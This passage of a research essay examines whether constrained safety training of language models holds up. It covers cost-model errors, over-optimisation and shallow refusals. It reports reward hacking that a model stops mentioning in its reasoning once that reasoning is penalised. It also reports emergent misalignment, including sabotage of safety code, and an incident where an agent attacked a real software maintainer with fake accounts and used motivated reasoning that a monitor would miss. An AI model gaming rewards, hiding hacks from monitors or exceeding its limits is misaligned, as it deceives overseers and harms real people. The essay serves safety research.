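The version they train on is weaker. It ranks each model's costs from lowest to highest, compares them rank by rank, adds up the gaps where the trained model's cost is lower, and requires the total to reach a set amount. It ignores gaps where the trained model's cost is higher. Suppose the reference model's responses all have a cost of 0, while the trained model's have a cost of −2 nine times in ten and 10 the rest of the time. The total is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the trained model meets a requirement of 1.8 even though one response in ten has become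 much worse. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not certify dominance. Developers can, however, give more weight to the highest-cost responses. If only the worst tenth counted, this model's total would be zero and it would fail.

Chittepu and colleagues report that the method made models less harmful than Safe RLHF did, at similar helpfulness. The case against plain averages therefore seems strong. The alternatives are practical, but they all rely on the same kind of learned scorer.

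### Errors in the cost model

Dai and colleagues trained a unified cost model on data from all three rounds of Safe RLHF. It correctly classified 85.83 per cent of responses as safe or unsafe. When picking the more harmful of two responses, it agreed with the crowdworkers 70.44 per cent of the time. The first round's cost model classified 95.62 per cent of its test data correctly, but accuracy fell to about 85 per cent in the later rounds, which included adversarial prompts.

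As a rough calculation, suppose that half of the reference model's responses are harmful, as was roughly true of Alpaca-7B, and that the cost model misclassifies 14.17 per cent of harmful responses and the same share of harmless ones. If training removed every response that the cost model scored as unsafe and changed nothing else, 14 per cent of the remaining responses would be harmful.

Training also favours responses with a high reward, and a detailed harmful answer may earn more than a refusal. If each harmful response that the cost model misses earns one point more than the harmless ones, the formula for the best policy multiplies its relative probability by e^(1/β). At β = 1, the harmful share becomes 31 per cent. At β = 0.1, the coefficient in Safe RLHF, it exceeds 99.9 per cent.

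Dai and colleagues did far better than this, with a final rate of 2.45 per cent. The reward model probably did not give the missed responses high scores as consistently as the calculation assumes, training stops well short of the theoretical optimum, and new labels in each round corrected some of the errors. The calculation still shows that a cost model's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how much harm will remain after training.

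Pandit and colleagues argue that some of the errors come from how Dai and colleagues trained the cost model. A prompt with k responses gives k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels of safe or unsafe, so six responses give 15 comparisons and six labels. The comparisons can outweigh the labels, so that the model scores a safe response as unsafe only because the others were safer.

They also found that the cost model reacted to words more than to meaning. For example, one user asked how a character in a novel might pick a lock, and the response suggested calling a locksmith or waiting. The cost model scored this harmless answer as unsafe. Such mistakes make a model less helpful, and a scorer that relies on keywords can also miss harmful responses that don't contain them.

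Pandit and colleagues therefore trained their own cost model on labels alone, and it matched human judgements about 92 per cent of the time. But Dai and colleagues had found that using a plain safety classifier as the cost model reduced harm much less than combining labels with rankings. The difference may come from the data, since Pandit and colleagues curated their own. They also labelled anything that could assist misuse as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, which makes the labels more consistent but defines harm differently.

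A more accurate scorer helps most when optimisation is weak. In the calculation above, reducing the error rate to 8 per cent lowers the harmful share from 31 to 19 per cent at β = 1, but at β = 0.1, where optimisation is stronger, the share remains above 99.9 per cent.

### Over-optimisation

Researchers call this effect over-optimisation. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in 2022, using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised language models to score well on those smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

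For best-of-N sampling, the improvement in the score given by the large model was d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the scorer. The improvement peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times as large. It declined less with larger scorers trained on more data.

In 2023 Ted Moskovitz and colleagues proposed a remedy for systems that combine several scorers. They estimated the point beyond which raising each score stopped improving true quality, and used constraints, enforced with Lagrange multipliers, to keep each score from passing it. But finding these points requires a trustworthy measure of quality, which developers lack.

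Peng and colleagues provide a more recent measurement for safety constraints, using both their cost model and GPT-4 to score the trained models. They trained against the cost model, so its scores may be too favourable, whereas GPT-4 played no part in training. On Alpaca-7B, RePO reduced the share of unsafe responses by a factor of 14 according to the cost model, but only by a factor of 2.7 according to GPT-4. For Safe RLHF, the factors were 5.9 and 1.6. Both scorers show an improvement, with RePO ahead, but the improvement is much smaller according to GPT-4.

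Another cause of this discrepancy is that GPT-4 judged a different and partly harder set of prompts. It also rated the untrained models as less safe. But Peng and colleagues mention a more direct sign of over-optimisation. They had to balance the scales of the two objectives carefully to keep the model from producing meaningless text that both scorers might rate highly.

### A penalty on written reasoning

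A scorer can also be accurate about the wrong thing. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of earning a high score without doing the task as intended, also known as reward hacking. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

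- The frequency of terms related to hacking in the reasoning fell by 61 per cent.
- Signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26 per cent.
- The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the 26 per cent rise reflects an equal rise in the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks fell only from about 89 to 80. A developer who watched only the reasoning would have seen fewer hacks even though the total had risen.

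This can happen even in a simple model of the incentives. Suppose a hack earns one extra point, and mentioning it incurs a penalty of λ. An honest solution earns 0, a hack that the model mentions earns 1 − λ, and a silent hack earns 1. Silent hacking is the best policy for every positive λ. If the developers instead required that the reasoning never mention a hack, silent hacking would fully satisfy the requirement. A better solver or a more accurate detector of mentions would not help, because the requirement restricts what the model writes about hacking, rather than the hacking the developers care about.

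The evidence comes from only one small run that was not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty suppressed them, but it does not show that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, since reinforcement learning often increases hacking anyway. The effect may also vary between models. According to Cheng, Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which could make silent hacking easier to learn.

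A related result suggests that a penalty can lead to misleading reasoning even if it doesn't target reasoning about hacks. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, open models trained with a KL penalty learned to hack while their written reasoning described a real attempt to solve the problem. Ordinary-looking reasoning may keep the penalty low, because the text then diverges from the reference model's mainly in the few tokens that carry out the hack.

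### The reply from constrained learning

Researchers who favour constrained training can answer that these are faults in particular constraints and that developers can correct them. In Google's run, the obvious correction is to penalise hacks in the solutions and leave the reasoning unpenalised. Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning, and cites this run as an example of why.

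Developers can try to reduce harmful responses in three ways. They can train more accurate cost models, as Pandit and colleagues did, limit bad cases instead of averages, or collect new labels as the model changes. The third seems the most important, because it addresses the errors that training exploits. In each round, Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers label responses from the current model, so a harmful response that the old cost model had missed could enter the data for the next one.

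Stricter constraints help only to the extent that the scorer is accurate. A 5 per cent limit on the violation rate means little if the scorer is wrong about 14 per cent of responses. In RePO, every safe response that the cost model wrongly scores as unsafe also pushes λ towards its cap, so the trained model may become needlessly cautious. A statistical test of the finished model cannot correct these errors if it uses the same scorer.

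Relabelling has a different weakness because it finds only the harms that labellers can recognise. In Google's run, someone reading only the reasoning would have agreed that the model was mentioning fewer hacks. People can often detect hacks in code by inspecting the solution, but they may be unable to judge advice whose harm appears months later, or work beyond their expertise. Dai and colleagues also describe the financial cost of this kind of research as substantial.

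### What evidence would decide the matter

The most informative measurement would be the *miss rate*, the share of responses scored as safe that careful human judges consider harmful. Researchers would have to measure it on the trained model's own responses, since training has selected those. The judges should not know which method produced each response.

One experiment could address both parts of the question. Researchers would train the same model with the same scorers separately under an average limit, a rectified limit and a chance constraint, and repeat each run with several strengths of KL penalty. After each round, judges would label a sample of responses, and the researchers would retrain the cost model on the new labels. Distinguishing a miss rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent would take about 2,300 labelled responses from each model (at 95 per cent confidence, with an 80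 per cent chance of detecting the difference). A large developer could easily collect that many.

If the miss rate fell from round to round and stayed low as the KL penalty weakened, the constrained school would have good evidence that meeting its constraints makes recognisable harm rare. If it rose again each time training resumed, relabelling would only be correcting errors as fast as optimisation exposed new ones. To measure harms that the judges cannot recognise, researchers would need tasks whose answers they know but hide from both the judges and the cost model, such as programs with planted flaws.

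## Do constraints met in training hold in use?

Even if the cost model is perfectly accurate, a training constraint applies only to an average over prompts that the developers chose. Users send other prompts, and many models go through further training before anyone uses them.

### When use differs from training

A short calculation shows how much change a constraint can withstand. Suppose no kind of prompt is more than w times as common in use as in training. Then

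violation rate in use ≤ w × violation rate in training.

The proof is the same as for quantilizers, with prompts in place of actions. If 0.1 per cent of training prompts lead to violations and no kind of prompt is more than 50 times as common in use as in training, the violation rate in use is at most 5 per cent.

The bound can be applied to broad topics, which are easier to count, only if violations are equally likely throughout each topic. Suppose medical questions make up 2 per cent of training prompts, one in twenty of them is about overdoses, and the model responds badly to every overdose question but to no other prompts. The overall violation rate is 0.1 per cent. If medical questions are still 2 per cent of prompts in use but are now all about overdoses, the rate rises to 2 per cent.

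The bound also requires a quantity that is never negative, but the average cost in Safe RLHF can be negative. Suppose half the training prompts have a cost of 1 and the other half a cost of −1, so the average is 0. If the prompts with a cost of 1 grow to 90 per cent of prompts in use, the average rises to 0.8, though no prompt has doubled in frequency.

No useful bound remains when someone chooses the prompts. If the model always responds harmfully to one prompt, a person who sends only that prompt gets a violation rate of 100 per cent. If that prompt was one in a billion training prompts, w is a billion and the bound is far above 100 per cent.

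Long tasks can cause a similar problem even when the agent has no harmful intent. Each action affects what the agent reads next, so after hundreds of steps it may face a situation unlike any in its training.

### Many models meet the same constraints

Training determines a model's responses only to the prompts that training can generate, so many settings of the network's weights can meet the same constraints and still produce different responses to other prompts.

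Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google named this problem *underspecification* in 2020. They trained image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers that training started from. The classifiers' accuracy was almost equal on ordinary test images but varied much more on distorted ones. In 2021 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a related failure, *goal misgeneralisation*, in a video-game agent. During training, the coin that the agent had to collect was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end. This is a case of the inner misalignment that Hubinger and colleagues had predicted.

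Those systems were small, and nobody had trained them to be safe. More direct evidence now comes from language models that had safety training.

### Safety training that mainly changes the first words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared two chat models, from the Llama-2 and Gemma families, with their base models. Given 330 harmful instructions, each chat model began more than 96 per cent of its responses with a stock refusal such as "I cannot". The Llama-2 base model, which had no safety training, responded harmfully to 68.6 per cent of the instructions. When the researchers made its responses begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the harmful share fell to 2.1 per cent. They also measured how far each chat model's predictions had moved from its base model's over a harmful answer, and found most of the difference (KL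 divergence) in the first few tokens.

Both this shortcut and more thorough training can satisfy a limit on the rate of harmful responses. Suppose a model could turn back from a harmful response at three points. One model continues past the first point with probability 0.001 and never turns back after that. Another continues past each point with probability 0.1. Both respond harmfully once in a thousand times. If an unusual situation raises the chance of passing the first point to 0.5 for both models, the first responds harmfully half the time and the second once in 200 times.

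Qi and colleagues explain why training tends to produce the first kind of model. People who write example responses do not start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so there are almost no harmful continuations for training to correct.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. When a model learns from an example, the push on the score of each correct token is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. A base model might give the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01, so the push is 0.99. Once the refusal has begun, the rest is easy to predict, and a token with a probability of 0.99 gets a push of only 0.01. They prove that if the base model gives every later token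 a probability above 1 − ε, those tokens' contribution at the start of training is at most roughly proportional to √ε. In the two Llama models they measured, however, later tokens had probabilities of only around 0.5, so the real effect is probably weaker. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) suggests another cause, that early tokens receive more of the training signal because they influence every later prediction.

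Different training reduces the problem, so it does not seem inherent in language models. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama-2 chat model further with 256 safety examples, many of which began harmfully and then turned into a refusal. In tests of recovery from a bad start, the model's failure rate fell from 42–57 per cent to 3–5 per cent, with little loss of general usefulness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged version of DPO suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard DPO, and that this lasted well into the response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. In its own design, the model assesses the request before deciding whether to answer, and the effect of training spreads across that assessment.

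A constraint on average cost would not lead developers to any of these methods, because it counts only responses the model is likely to give. Developers have to add unlikely cases deliberately.

### Loss of safety after harmless training

Businesses often train a finished model further for a particular job. Qi and colleagues did this with three harmless tasks, then repeated the harmful-instruction test. They also tried a constrained version of the training that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to their original values. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses. Before the extra training, the rate was 1.5% for Llama-2 and 1.8% for Gemma.

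| Task | Llama-2, ordinary training | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary training | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

Llama-2 lost much of its safety on two of the tasks, while Gemma lost hardly any. A safety test before the extra training would not have revealed this difference, because the two models looked almost equally safe then. The constraint prevented most of the loss of safety, but it lowered Llama-2's accuracy by about four percentage points in mathematics and by less on the other tasks.

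In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found larger losses with less data. They trained models to refuse nearly all harmful requests, then trained them further on 100 harmless examples. The rate of harmful responses reached as much as 85.7 per cent. The examples that conflicted least with safety did about as much damage as a random selection or the examples that conflicted most. This is evidence against an earlier explanation, that the damage comes from a few unusual examples that developers could screen out.

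The models could still recognise harmful requests. Signs of refusal still built up inside the network as it processed a request, but signs of compliance built up faster. When the researchers copied internal activity between the safe and damaged versions, the last layers largely determined whether the model refused. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10 per cent, and a few safety examples restored the refusals. The damage is therefore easy to repair, provided that somebody tests the model again after the extra training. Methods that restrict how the weights change also reduced the damage, but they worked less well as the amount of new data grew.

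### Broad misbehaviour from a narrow lesson

Further training on one subject can also cause misbehaviour on unrelated ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some of the misaligned answers said that AI should enslave humans.

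In the control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. The broad misbehaviour did not appear. A cost model that scored only the code would have given both datasets the same scores.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a similar effect from reward hacking. Its researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning on real training tasks where cheating was possible. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, and in one test it tried to sabotage safety research code 12 per cent of the time. Standard safety training on chat prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved on agentic tasks. A limit on average cost over chat prompts would not have covered that misbehaviour. *(Some)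 Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found some of the same spread from cheating to other misbehaviour in open models.

Both studies also suggest a remedy, since what a model learns from an action depends on how the request presents it. When Anthropic's researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

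### An agent that called its own attack harmful

In July 2026 a released model violated its limits outside the laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models on a cybersecurity challenge to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among the 43 runs of its model Claude Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases.

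*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the most severe case. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

Rates from a broad collection of tasks would have given little warning. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts from the company's tests and training, which found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. That is one in 2.3 million even among the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan flagged. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about one in five runs of AISI's challenge. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed, but the two rates differ by a factor of several hundred thousand,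 and a factor w that large would make the bound on violations useless.

During the original test, Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted simulated "personas", possibly because it misunderstood the situation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident with simulated tools. When an agent's working memory fills up, it continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers added up to 16 statements to this summary, saying or implying that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They either let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation.

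With about four added statements, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 statements, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs (preparing an attack counted as continuing). When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25. An explicit ban therefore worked much better than facts from which the model could have inferred one, but it was not reliable.

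Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since the mismatch between the models' answers and actions was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 also gave more invalid reasons than the other models, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated an instruction file for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training favoured reasoning that let the model finish its task, but they had no access to the training and describe their evidence as indirect.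 They also suggest that safety training may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, much as Anthropic's chat-based training had failed to carry over to agents.

In a wider evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Six other models did so in 8 per cent or fewer. Models can behave differently when they think they are being tested, so the low rates of the newest Anthropic models may not reflect better alignment. GPT-5.5, another model with a rate of zero, mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping. A more capable model with the same dispositions might get past those obstacles, so if a model meets a constraint because it lacks the ability to break it, its successor may not meet it.

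### Reimposing the constraint in later training

Supporters of constrained training can answer that developers should apply the constraint at every stage, including the last. Entesari and Fazlyab's chance-constrained fine-tuning and the five-token constraint of Qi and colleagues both do this. Gradient projection, a related approach, removes the part of each training step that would damage something the developers want to keep.

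Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, used projection to protect general ability during safety training. They calculated the directions in which changes to the weights affect performance on a small set of general tasks, then removed the part of the safety update along those directions. For example, if the safety update is (3, 4) and general ability depends only on the first weight, the weights change by (0, 4). The method improved the balance between safety and ability in two open models.

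To preserve safety during later training, developers would have to use the method to protect safety instead of ability, by removing movement along safety-sensitive directions from the new task's updates. Sun and colleagues did not test this, and they claim only that their method preserves ability for sufficiently small steps (to first order).

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how a safety constraint met in training can fail when the model is trained on a new task. Suppose a model has two weights, a and s, both starting at zero. The safety loss is s², and the new task's loss is −a − k·a·s, where k is a constant. At the start, the new task's loss slopes only along a, so training looks harmless. But as a grows, the slope along s grows too, and training begins to change s. After a short training time t, a is about t and s is about kt²/2, so the safety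 loss is about k²t⁴/4, and doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

Springer and colleagues prove that early in training the damage grows at least this fast if safety depends on a few sensitive directions, the new task does not initially push along them, and the curvature of its loss later bends training towards them. They conclude that first-order defences are insufficient. This seems too strong for methods that keep recalculating the projection, since removing the movement along s at every step would stop the drift completely in the two-weight example. The result is a stronger objection to methods that find the sensitive directions only once. Real methods fall in between, because they estimate those directions from small samples and update them only periodically.

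Projection also requires whoever does the later training to apply it. A company that offers further training as a service can build the constraint in, but anyone who downloads an open model can leave it out.

### Enforcing the constraint while the model answers

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and apply the constraint as it produces responses. Chittepu and colleagues do this with Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), which chooses among the model's responses using r − λc, the reward minus λ times the cost. The constraint on average cost carries over directly when the method scores complete responses. When it guides the choice of each token instead, λ is only a guide, because an exact calculation would have to average over every possible continuation.

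LARA calculates λ from a small sample of prompts, so the value can be wrong for others. In the earlier example with a harmful answer and a refusal, λ = 1 met a cost limit of 0 when the reference model gave each response half the time. If prompts in use led the reference model to give the harmful answer 90 per cent of the time, harmful answers would make up 90 per cent of the output at λ = 1, and the average cost would be 0.8. Meeting the limit again would require raising λ to about 2.10. Developers can recalculate λ without retraining the model, but they first have to notice the change and collect new prompts.

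Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, avoid this problem by limiting risk on each prompt separately. Their method scores several candidate answers and a safe fallback, such as a refusal, for helpfulness and risk. It then solves a small optimisation problem to find the most helpful option, or random mixture of options, whose risk exceeds the fallback's by no more than a set limit. If no candidate qualifies, it gives the fallback. The limit applies to every prompt, regardless of how common the prompt is or who chose it.

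A mixture of answers can still meet a cap on average risk while sometimes giving an answer that exceeds it. Suppose one answer has a helpfulness of 3 and a risk of 2, another has a helpfulness of 2 and a risk of 0.5, and the cap is 1. The most helpful mixture that meets the cap gives the riskier answer one time in three.

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh report that their method achieved the best trade-off between safety and helpfulness in 14 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. When both used the same external scorer, their method kept 81 more responses that people judged safe than the best simple cut-off did. The method's guarantee assumes a limit on the scorer's error. The standard version gets its scores by asking the model itself whether each answer is helpful and whether it is harmful.

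In the AISI incident, a self-check before each action might have stopped the attack, since Mythos 5 often judged an attack correctly when asked about it separately. But it did so reliably only after the researchers added several clarifications that were absent from the original run. A monitor that relies on the model's reasoning has the same weakness. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed a similar incident because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

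Reading the model's internal state may avoid some of this. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a signal of harmfulness inside language models that becomes clearer as a harmful response gets longer. A system could check for this signal while the model is answering and stop a harmful response partway through.

For agents, small risks at each step also add up. If each action has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing serious harm, a task of 1,000 actions has a 63 per cent chance of causing it at least once.

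Some constraints do not depend on a scorer or on the model's cooperation. An agent without a network connection cannot attack an outside project, whatever it concludes about the people who run that project. AISI has since strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its tests, on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model misbehaves. Such limits are hard to apply to an agent that needs the internet to do its job.
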